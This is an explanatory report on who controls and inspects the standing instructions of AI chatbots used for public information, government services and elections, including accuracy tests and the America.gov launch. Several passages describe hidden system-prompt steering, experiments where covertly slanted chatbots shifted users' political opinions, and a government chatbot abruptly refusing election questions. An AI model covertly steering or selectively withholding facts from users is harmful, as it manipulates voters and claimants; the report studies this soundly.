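# AI systems in public information, government services and dispute resolution: who controls their instructions and who may inspect them

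## How AI systems come between the public and its institutions

An AI intermediary is an AI system through which people reach an institution's information, services or decisions, in place of direct contact with its staff or documents. Someone who would once have phoned a benefits office or read its leaflet now asks a chatbot and acts on the reply. Several governments offer such chatbots. The United States opened America.gov in September 2026, and Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reported that it uses Google's AI to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources. Britain has GOV.UK Chat, which draws on the government's main website. Search companies, publishers and some bodies that settle disputes also offer the public similar systems.

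AI systems used in public information, government services and dispute resolution all run under standing instructions, which are text and settings that are in place before a user types anything and that shape every answer. Users rarely see these instructions, so a person who gets a wrong or slanted answer cannot tell whether it came from a mistake, a policy or a recent edit. It therefore matters who can edit the instructions and who outside the organisation may inspect them.

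### Models, systems, providers and deployers

A language model is a program that produces text using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, developers run examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Developers do not write out the model's rules, so if it gives the wrong deadline for a benefit, there is no line of code containing that deadline for an engineer to correct.

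The model is only one part of the AI system that a member of the public uses. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. The system and the model can come from different organisations, as when a company runs its customer service chatbot on another company's model.

The provider is the company that trains the underlying model. The deployer is the company, agency or tribunal that offers a system built on that model to the public or to its own staff. For example, Anthropic supplies the model for GOV.UK Chat and the Government Digital Service (GDS) runs the chatbot, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in October 2025. Amazon Web Services hosts the model. One company can hold both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

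The European Union's AI Act uses the same two words but defines them differently. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name is a provider. An agency that builds a chatbot on a purchased model can therefore be a provider under EU law even though it did not train the model.

### The layers behind one answer

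Training is the slowest part of a system to change. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, post-training, refines the result, partly by rewarding the outputs the developers want. The provider normally controls both stages. GDS does no training for GOV.UK Chat.

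Some providers publish the rules of behaviour they train towards. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. A few hard rules apply to everyone, but most of the rest are defaults that a developer or user can override. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. The text can change in a day, but the model's behaviour changes only after further training, and OpenAI generally writes the document to be up to three months ahead of its models. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, say that Anthropic's equivalent, a long document, plays a crucial role in training, and that Anthropic may also use some narrower guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely. Outsiders can therefore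 learn most of what the providers intend from the published rules, but not how much of the detail is missing.

The system prompt is the written part of the standing instructions. The model receives it at the start of each conversation, and it takes precedence over what the user types. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts, treats them as the main way a developer turns a general model into a particular product, and points out that a well-trained model can still work against its users if the prompt leads it to. The deployer normally writes the prompt, but the provider does so when it runs its own chatbot. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) stresses that an edit needs no retraining and can take effect at once, and reproduces several edits that xAI made to the prompt of its Grok chatbot within one week in July 2025.

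Most text in system prompts is fairly dull. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the text of 407 prompts from 62 vendors and assigned about 58% of the words to tool use and about 5% to safety policy. These shares are approximate, because the automatic sorting put only 35 of 48 sampled passages in the right category. They also compared five prompts that Anthropic had published with unofficial copies for the same models. The published versions averaged 3,080 words and the unofficial ones 20,215. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the longer copies are accurate, but some gap is to be expected, because Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that for current models it carries one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. The page's updates also do not apply to systems that other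 organisations build on Anthropic's models.

Government bodies that deploy AI systems have their own reasons for secrecy. The Government Digital Service decided to publish the code for its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, but keep the prompts private, because its tests had shown that the prompts would significantly help anyone trying to make the system misbehave (*Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, 2025).

Many systems also search a set of documents before answering and pass the passages they find to the model with the question. The pages' writers control what there is to find, while the deployer chooses which pages to include and how to rank them. GOV.UK holds more than 700,000 pages, of which roughly 100,000 remain in the chatbot's database after the Government Digital Service (GDS) removes documents likely to contain personal data or otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot. The website's publishing software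 sends a new copy each time an official publishes or updates a page, so a correction can reach the chatbot without any action by the chatbot team. GDS also reports in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that its staff weight types of document so that more current and relevant ones rank higher. Changing the weights involves adjusting settings and testing.

Filters screen both the user's question and the system's reply. On GOV.UK Chat, a pattern check rejects any question containing a phone number, email address or card number. A second language model checks each draft reply for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice, and the user sees only replies that pass. The deployer usually sets such filters and can change them about as quickly as the prompt, although the provider may also run its own.

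A deployer can also use stored answers, which are fixed replies to expected questions, instead of having the model compose a reply. These are as easy to edit as a web page. GDS does something similar with its question router, which sorts messages into types such as greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions, then picks from a predefined set of ways to respond. GDS does not patch the system for individual questions, reasoning that every improvement has to work across the whole site.

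The provider decides which model versions exist. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, for example, record the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The deployer chooses among the versions on offer and can switch by changing a setting once it has tested the replacement. DSIT's record gives the exact dated version that GOV.UK Chat used in October 2025, a detail most users of any chatbot could not find out.

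### One question about a deadline

Suppose a country pays a winter heating allowance. The main page on the agency's website gives 31 January as the last day to claim. A separate page on late claims extends the deadline to 28 February for people who were in hospital in January. On 6 February, a woman just home from hospital asks the agency's chatbot whether she can still claim. The right answer is that she can, for another 22 days.

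The system first passes a claimant's question through a filter. If the agency has recently set the filter to reject messages that contain health information, the word "hospital" is enough for the system to ask her to rephrase. If she leaves the word out, the system may classify her message as a simple deadline question and return a stored answer that the last day to claim was 31 January. Although this answer is accurate, it causes her to lose the allowance.

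If no stored answer applies, the system searches the website. The page on late claims is four years old, so a new weighting that favours recent pages pushes it down the ranking, and only the main page reaches the model. The official responsible for the late-claims page could produce the same result by taking it down for revision.

Even if both pages get through, one line in the system prompt can still determine whether the answer is right. The system gives the right answer if the line is "Check whether any exception fits the user's situation", but probably not if it is "state the main rule in no more than two sentences".

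Training also affects the answer. The model may have learned an older rule from web pages written six years ago, when late claims closed in mid-February. GDS instructs its model to ignore its training data and use only GOV.UK content, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The provider's rules of behaviour affect whether the model mentions an exception the user didn't ask about. If the provider trains its next version to be briefer, the answer could omit the exception once the agency switches to it, even though the agency has rewritten nothing.

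Finally, the draft reply advises her to claim by 28 February and enclose her discharge letter. A strict filter that blocks advice withholds this reply and sends a general message with a link instead.

She cannot see which of these happened, and the next claimant, who gets much the same treatment, can't either. A clerk who forgets the rule on late claims misleads the people at one counter, but a bad edit affects everyone who asks until somebody notices it.

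### When a tool becomes an intermediary

Officials also use AI systems while still dealing with the public themselves. A caseworker might ask for a summary of a claimant's file or a draft letter, check it against the rules, correct it and sign it. The system is then a tool, because an official who knows the work can overrule it before it affects anyone, and the claimant still deals with a person.

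When an AI system answers the public's questions, nobody at the institution reads the answer before the user does. In DSIT's entry on human review for GOV.UK Chat, the human reviewer is the user, whom the system encourages to check the linked pages. This may be reasonable for a service that gives information and makes no decisions, but it relies on the person who knew least about the subject to check the answer.

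An AI system that drafts letters for officials can in effect become an intermediary between them and the public without any change in its software. This happens, for example, when an official who has to sign forty letters an hour still has the formal power to overrule the drafts but not the time to do it.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services*, distinguish chatbots that answer from training alone, answer engines that also search for current material, and agents that carry out tasks such as bookings or form submissions. On their account, all three stand between the user and the source. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, write that intermediaries can differ in whether they represent one side or go between both, whose interests they advance, and how far they determine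 what is possible in the relationship. The last of these is easy to overlook in a public service. A chatbot that declines requests for advice limits what a citizen can ask through that route, however accurate its answers are.

### Dependence

An institution, or the public it serves, depends on an AI intermediary if it could not soon stop using the intermediary without unacceptable expense or disruption. Four tests help to judge whether this is so.

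- What share of the people who need the institution use the system?
- Does another route remain open?
- How long would a return to that route take?
- Do staff still have the knowledge to do the work themselves?

GOV.UK Chat passes most of these comfortably. DSIT limited the test it recorded in October 2025 to 2,000 people over four weeks. GDS has since begun opening the chatbot to everyone with the GOV.UK app, though its availability is little evidence of how many people use it. People can still search and browse as usual, and if GDS switched the chatbot off, the pages behind it and the officials who write them would remain. Singapore's government, which began testing its own chatbot in 2026, has also said that its chatbot does not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

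Such statements describe the present. DSIT lists less reliance on traditional channels among the expected benefits of GOV.UK Chat, and an agency can keep a helpline officially open while cutting the staff who answer it. America.gov currently gives only information, but applications and renewals are planned from 2027. Staff knowledge is probably the hardest of the four to monitor, because its loss causes no visible failure while the system works. A tribunal with few users could depend heavily on its AI system if the last clerk who knew its procedures has retired, while a chatbot with millions of users might be easy to give up.

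### Accountability

Accountability, in its basic sense, is a duty to explain oneself to someone who can impose consequences. Both parts are necessary. An official who explains a decision to someone with no power over it has not been held to account, and neither have staff whose manager punishes them without asking what happened.

If a clerk had told the woman that she was too late, she could complain, a supervisor could ask the clerk for reasons, and an appeal body might restore the allowance. If a chatbot told her, the explanation may lie with whoever wrote a web page, the team that wrote the prompt or the provider that trained the model, and she has no way of knowing which to ask. However, DSIT's record names a senior responsible owner for GOV.UK Chat. GDS also keeps questions and answers for 12 months and logs access to the administration system, so someone inside government could reconstruct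 much of what happened.

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a transparency and accountability tool, and publishing it does let people check whether a behaviour was intended. But the document covers only the model, not other parts of the product, and it gives no outside body the power to demand records or order a correction. Those powers usually come from law or a contract.

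## AI systems as a source of public information

People get public information from AI systems mainly by asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, or by reading the AI summary that a search engine places above its list of links. People choose to use a chatbot, but the search company decides which searches get a summary, whether or not the user wants one.

### News

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The yearly *Digital News Report* (2026) from the Reuters Institute at Oxford is based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% said AI was their main source. Much of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette noted that the same data show no rise in Britain or the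 United States.

Pew Research Center, which asks Americans a different question, did find a small rise. In its *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9% of adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 75% said they never did. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that the share has risen since 2025. Of those who ever get news this way, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

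People who use chatbots for news tend to be young and to follow the news closely. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of the youngest age group and 5% of the oldest use chatbots for news each week, as do 18% of the heaviest news consumers. Most of these users probably read or watch the same stories elsewhere. The most common use, reported by 42% of users, is asking a follow-up question. A third ask whether a news source is reliable, so the chatbot's instructions can affect how much people trust other outlets as well as what they learn from the chatbot.

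AI search summaries reach far more people. About 77% of US adults come across them at least sometimes (Eddy 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*), but fewer say they read them. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 60% said they did and another 10% were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

Seven in ten Americans get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true, according to *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026). This does not mean that most Americans now get their news from AI summaries, because Google turns its summaries off for some news searches, especially on breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead. It leaves them on for many background questions about the same events. Google chose this limit and could lift it.

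### Elections and official guidance

Estimates of how many Americans used AI for information about the November 2026 midterm elections range from 8% to about 40%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported the lowest figure, with 8% of adults using chatbots in this way. In late September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults and found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cited the highest figure, two in five, from a National Conference on Citizenship survey.

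Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Pew asked about chatbots, while AP-NORC asked about AI in general and counted people who only planned to use it. Someone who reads an AI search summary about a candidate has used AI without opening a chatbot.

The AP-NORC poll also found that about 12% had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, and 10% to find out how to register. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) points out that Americans would once have taken these questions to an election office or a librarian. Another 10% had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. Gottfried and colleagues found that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, which could include information about taxes, benefits and visas.

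### Whether the public depends on them

On these figures, the public does not yet depend on chatbots for news or election information. Few people use them for this, and those who do could return to other sources the same day. In May, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 people how they were likely to learn about candidates and weighted the responses to match registered voters. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 68% named news articles, 62% named conversations with friends, family or colleagues, and 15% named a chatbot.

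Search is harder to judge. Users can still find information through the ordinary links below the AI summary, but the same company writes the summary's instructions and ranks the links. A user who distrusts one has to rely on the other or switch to another search engine.

The remaining test of dependence is whether there are still people who can do the work without AI. For news, these people are reporters, and publishers fear that readers who get answers from chatbots will stop visiting the sites that pay for the reporting. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% from search. But only 9% use chatbots for news at all, so the 4% is nearly half of them, although people may overstate how often they click. The results are therefore less alarming for publishers than the gap between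 4% and 19% suggests, but they don't rule out a slow loss of income and staff that readers would not notice until they needed the reporting.

### How accurate the answers are

The largest test of election answers in 2026 covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two kinds of AI answers in Google Search. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to run it. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them in the same words about every candidate in 63 closely fought races. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that they had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

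In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

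Two of the companies responded in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, a November report on the test by the US public radio network NPR. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other firms use to build products on its models. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

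A separate test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, ranked OpenAI and Anthropic in the same order. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states in June 2026, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions were ordinary voter questions, and the team wrote a full answer to each of these from official sources before grading. In English, 89% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, compared with 64% from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 61% from Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

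Across all six models, 29% of the English answers to ordinary questions were inadequate. More than half of these were incomplete rather than false. They gave the main point correctly but left out something the voter needed, like the late-claims exception in the heating allowance example. About 12% of all the answers were outdated or inaccurate, close to the figure in Gardner's report. ISD picked states with recent changes in the law or ongoing lawsuits, where models are most likely to be out of date, so the national rate may be lower. It also asked each question only once, and the same model can answer differently on another try.

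Chatbots do worse on harder tasks. For the *Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county and collected more than 3,000. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many of the mistakes came from websites with false information that seemed to be partly AI-written. A voter guide must get dozens of facts about one address right, so chatbots could fail often at this task and still make mistakes much less often on single questions.

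In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The answers date from mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. The graders worked for broadcasters whose reporting the chatbots used, so they had expert knowledge of the stories but also a stake in the result.

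None of these numbers measures whether people would be better informed without AI. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the alternative matters, since few voters will spend hours researching at a county office. A year earlier, he would have advised them to use an ordinary search instead, but AI tools have since become more accurate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert NPR interviewed said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

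### Error, bias and deliberate steering

A wrong answer can have three different explanations. An error is a mistake or omission that favours nobody. Bias is a consistent lean towards or against some group, party or view, whether or not anyone intended it. Deliberate steering occurs when somebody who controls the system sets it up to lean. A steered answer can consist entirely of true statements, for example when the system follows an instruction to mention one candidate's achievements and the other's scandals.

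Both election tests checked answers against official rules, which is a good way to find errors. Anyone with the same questions and rules could repeat the work.

To find bias, a tester has to ask matched questions and compare the answers. In ISD's test, models gave accurate and complete answers to 71% of the ordinary questions in English but only 55% in Spanish. In Gardner's report, 32% of the Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. By the definition above, this is a bias against Spanish-speaking voters, though nothing suggests that any company intended it. Political bias can also be unintended. Velez thinks the current tools probably favour more vocal candidates because a system that searches the web finds more from them.

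Some tests mix the categories. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by the company Forum AI in which answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. The 90% therefore includes many answers with no factual errors, and it does not separate slanted answers from badly sourced ones. The nonprofit's test included questions built on attacks against Democratic candidates but no matching set for Republicans, so that part of it cannot show whether the chatbots treat the parties alike.

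Steering is even harder to detect, because it depends on what somebody did and why, and a tester sees only answers. A test can also bypass the steering. ISD reached five of its six models through developer interfaces, which do not necessarily carry the system prompts and filters of the consumer apps. If one of those five companies had put a biased instruction in its app's system prompt, ISD's test would probably have missed it. Anthropic relied on the same technical point in its reply to the nonprofit, but to argue that its consumer product is better than the test suggested.

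Testing through the consumer app removes that problem, but answers can vary with who is asking, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, a report on work by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III. The three told Hsu that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. A tester who uses a new account sees only what new users see, and would miss an instruction that applied to, say, people in one state.

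Repeated testing can at least show that something has changed. Over the nonprofit's whole study, chatbots cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. The companies may have edited their settings, switched models or lost access to some sites, but outsiders cannot tell which, or who decided it. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a more visible shift, in which Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude became more willing to answer questions about the midterms.

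### How far instructions can move opinions

Because steering is hard to detect, researchers run experiments in which they do the steering themselves. They write slanted instructions for a chatbot, randomly assign people to different versions and measure any change in their views. These experiments show how steering can affect people's views, but not how often companies do it. Public records of edits to the Grok chatbot's instructions do show that a company can change political content within days.

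*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a hidden edit to a system prompt. The study recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Some got a chatbot instructed to respond as a radical left-wing Democrat, some got one instructed to respond as a radical right-wing Republican, and the rest got one with neither instruction. The participants could not see the instructions.

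Participants then did two tasks. In the first, they gave their opinions on little-known political topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), before and after talking to the chatbot. In the second, they played a mayor dividing a budget among four public services, and could revise the division after discussing it with the chatbot. In both tasks, people moved towards the chatbot's side, including people from the opposite party. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, though the link was weak.

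With three chatbots and two parties, each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment is better evidence that an effect exists than of its size. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm views, where opinions should be easiest to shift. They measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, had a conversation of about nine minutes on average in which the model argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The team compared them with people who had not had such a conversation.

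The experiments measured the effect of the instructions separately from that of the model. Models given a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinion by about 8 points, while those instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by nearly 11, or 27% more. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased the shift by up to 51%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. When the team combined the most effective methods, the average shift was about 16 points, and about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start.

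A deployer could get the 27% gain in persuasiveness just by rewriting a prompt to tell the model to use facts. The model was more convincing because it put more checkable claims into each reply, but 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

When the team followed up with some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

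Opinions of candidates seem harder to move than opinions on issues, at least in the United States. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. The shift may have been smaller in the United States because voters there had already heard a great deal about both candidates.

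### From paid experiments to ordinary life

A serious objection is that these results may not apply to the public at large. The participants were paid and read the replies with more attention than most people give to politics. Outside an experiment, someone who encounters a chatbot with an obvious agenda can close the window, ask another chatbot or talk to a friend. Few people would choose to let a chatbot argue with them about a ballot measure for nine minutes. Opponents also respond in a real campaign, whereas the participants heard only one side.

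A rough calculation shows how far AI persuasion could move public opinion. Suppose that the 21% of adults in the AP-NORC poll all consult AI about the same ballot issue, that every system they use argues for the same side, and that each conversation moves opinion as far as the fact-based instruction did. If 40% of the shift lasts a month, average agreement across all adults rises by about 0.9 points out of 100. With Pew's figure of 8% instead of 21%, the rise is about 0.3 points.

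Even these small effects would require all the companies to steer users the same way, because one company acting alone would reach fewer people. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, while every other chatbot has fewer users. The results are also measured in points of agreement with a statement, and a person can agree slightly more and still vote the same way. At present levels of use, a slanted instruction is therefore unlikely to swing national opinion on a well-known subject. It could matter in a close local contest, or on an issue that most people know only from a chatbot's answer.

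Some differences could instead make the effect larger in regular use than in the experiments. Participants had one conversation, while regular users may have hundreds, and the experiments did not measure whether small shifts add up. Regular users may also be more trusting, since the Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. And people may resist a system less when it appears to be giving neutral help than when it is plainly arguing a case. Fisher's experiment is the closest to this situation, but it is by far the smallest of the three.

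Search summaries could reach more people than chatbot conversations but influence each person less. Hackenburg's team also had models write persuasive messages of about 200 words, and found conversations roughly 40% to 50% more effective. A fixed text therefore has well over half the effect of a conversation when people read it carefully. People who glance at a summary before clicking a link will take in less, and summaries are not usually written to persuade.

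A field experiment would settle more of this than another laboratory study. The deployer would slightly change the system's prompt for a random share of its ordinary users, and researchers would survey both groups some weeks later. A company can run such a test on its own product at any time, but outside researchers need its permission, so they have to rely on paid volunteers and copies of the system.

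An instruction can also do harm without persuading anyone. A voter who asks for the registration deadline has no opinion to defend and will normally act on the date they are given. An instruction that made a chatbot leave out the deadline for one group of voters could keep some of them from voting without changing their political beliefs, so an experiment that measures attitudes would not detect the effect.

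## AI systems in government services

Governments use AI systems to answer questions about services, to carry out transactions such as renewing a licence, and to decide what people are entitled to or advise the officials who decide. A hidden change to a system's standing instructions can do harm in any of these roles, but the kind of harm and people's chances of noticing it vary by role.

### Answers, transactions and decisions

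When a system only answers questions, a hidden change can make it leave out an exception, discourage people from applying or refuse to discuss a whole subject. The woman in the heating allowance example was still entitled to her money after the chatbot misled her, but she couldn't appeal because nobody had made a legal decision.

AI systems that carry out transactions fill in forms, check documents and submit applications. A change to such a system can make a claim harder to complete without changing who qualifies. For example, an agency might handle a million online renewals a year, and someone might add a step that asks for one more document. If 2% of people give up at that step, 20,000 lose something they were entitled to, and the agency's records show only unfinished applications.

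When a system makes decisions, changing its instructions can change the outcome, for example by lowering the income at which it marks a claim as suspicious. The harm can be greatest here, but people usually also have more protection, since a formal refusal normally comes with a letter, reasons and a right of appeal. That protection is weaker if the system only advises a caseworker, because the letter carries the caseworker's name and the applicant may never learn that an AI system was involved.

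### America.gov

The US government's new chatbot, America.gov, has only the first of these roles so far, but the government plans to give it the second. President Trump launched the site on 29 September 2026. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings, purchasing and shared technology for federal agencies, operates it. The National Design Studio, a White House team that a presidential order established in August 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), built it. Users type or speak a question, or upload a document, and get an answer with links to official pages. They do not need an account.

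In *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026), Google presents its Gemini models as a way to help 100 million people reach federal services faster. Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, has said that the site also uses xAI's Grok. Scribner notes that the site does not prominently identify its models. At least four organisations (GSA, the Design Studio, Google and xAI) could therefore affect an answer, in addition to the agencies that write the pages behind it.

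The site tells users that "the accuracy of our answers is never influenced by third parties". GSA and the White House are not third parties, so this assurance does not cover changes they make.

On the day of the launch, Trump also signed Executive Order 14432, which makes America.gov "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government". The order covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, according to Bureaucracy Times' blog post *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). Tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that the order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. The White House budget office has 90 days, until 28 December 2026, to issue a memo on how agencies should carry out the order.

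The order also promises that the AI used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent. Transparency could mean publishing the system prompt and a record of changes to it, or just linking each answer to its sources, which the site already does. The budget office's memo could settle which kind of transparency agencies must provide.

According to Oberoi, the transactions planned for early 2027 include enrolling in Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people, and applying for a passport. People will have to sign in for these through Login.gov, the government's shared identity service. The White House had already told agencies in August to adopt Login.gov for public websites, although they may also offer commercial alternatives (Robles, 2026, *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites*).

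Once users sign in, an instruction could apply only to people of a certain age or benefit history. Testers of consumer chatbots already face this kind of problem.

Bureaucracy Times reports that the site's privacy page also includes a promise not to save conversations. This protects users, but it may leave GSA unable to establish later what answers the site gave a person who missed a deadline. Britain's GDS, by contrast, stores GOV.UK Chat conversations.

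A group of former government technology leaders wants the project to go further. In late October, they proposed changing the systems that determine eligibility for federal and state benefits and enrol people in them, according to *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (Robles, 2026). If the government adopted the proposal and used AI in those systems, AI would help decide what people are entitled to, as well as explain it.

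### Two days of answers about the 2020 election

Within hours of the launch, reporters noticed that the chatbot contradicted the president, and then that some of its answers had changed. All times below are Eastern.

- By noon on 29 September, the Associated Press had published a story on the contradictions, which ABC News carried as *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). Asked about 2020, the chatbot had replied that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome".
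- By 12:46 pm, when Scribner's article appeared, the chatbot had begun to decline some political questions. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that the change came while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The chatbot also declined to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.
- At 3:22 pm, Katz (2026), in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, reported that the site had stopped answering the question of who won.
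- At 5:35 pm, Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) passed on the White House's response to a CNN fact-checker who had asked about the answers.
- At about 9:15 am on 30 September, Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, asked who won and got a refusal to provide "political commentary, including election results". An editor in New Jersey also got refusals. A colleague in northwest Arkansas got the result, 306 electoral votes to 232, and in Jacksonville, Florida, the reply depended on how the user phrased the question.
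- By 4:47 pm that day, Lotz was again getting answers like those at the launch, including that Biden had won.

The chatbot still answered some questions that might embarrass the president. On 30 September the news agency AFP asked it whether inflation under Biden had been the worst ever, as Trump claims. It replied that official price data did not support this, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The same day it refused to answer AFP's question about fraud in 2020, which it had answered the day before.

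The White House said in a statement that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable federal information. It did not say whether anyone had changed how the site handles political questions. GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's request for information about the site's guardrails, the rules and filters that limit its replies. The chatbot refused to share its instructions, and any account it gave would have been weak evidence, because a model can describe its instructions wrongly.

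*Fortune* ran Weissert's report under a headline that said the White House "made the chatbot stop answering". The report describes the change in the answers but gives no evidence of who caused it.

### Why outsiders could not tell what had happened

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A model instructed to avoid political topics has to classify each question as political or not. A question about the 2020 result may be a borderline case, so the model answers it on one try and refuses on the next by chance. Gemini and Grok may also classify the same question differently. And the site stores some answers for up to two hours, so one user may get a new answer while another gets a stored one.

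Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, also thought chance could be responsible, but added that the guardrails could be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

Stored answers could explain why two people got different replies at the same moment. They could not explain why refusals were still appearing the next morning, because copies kept for two hours would have expired long before then. Chance and differences between the models could explain a mixture of answers and refusals at any time. They explain less well why several newsrooms got answers first and refusals later, though each may have asked only a few times.

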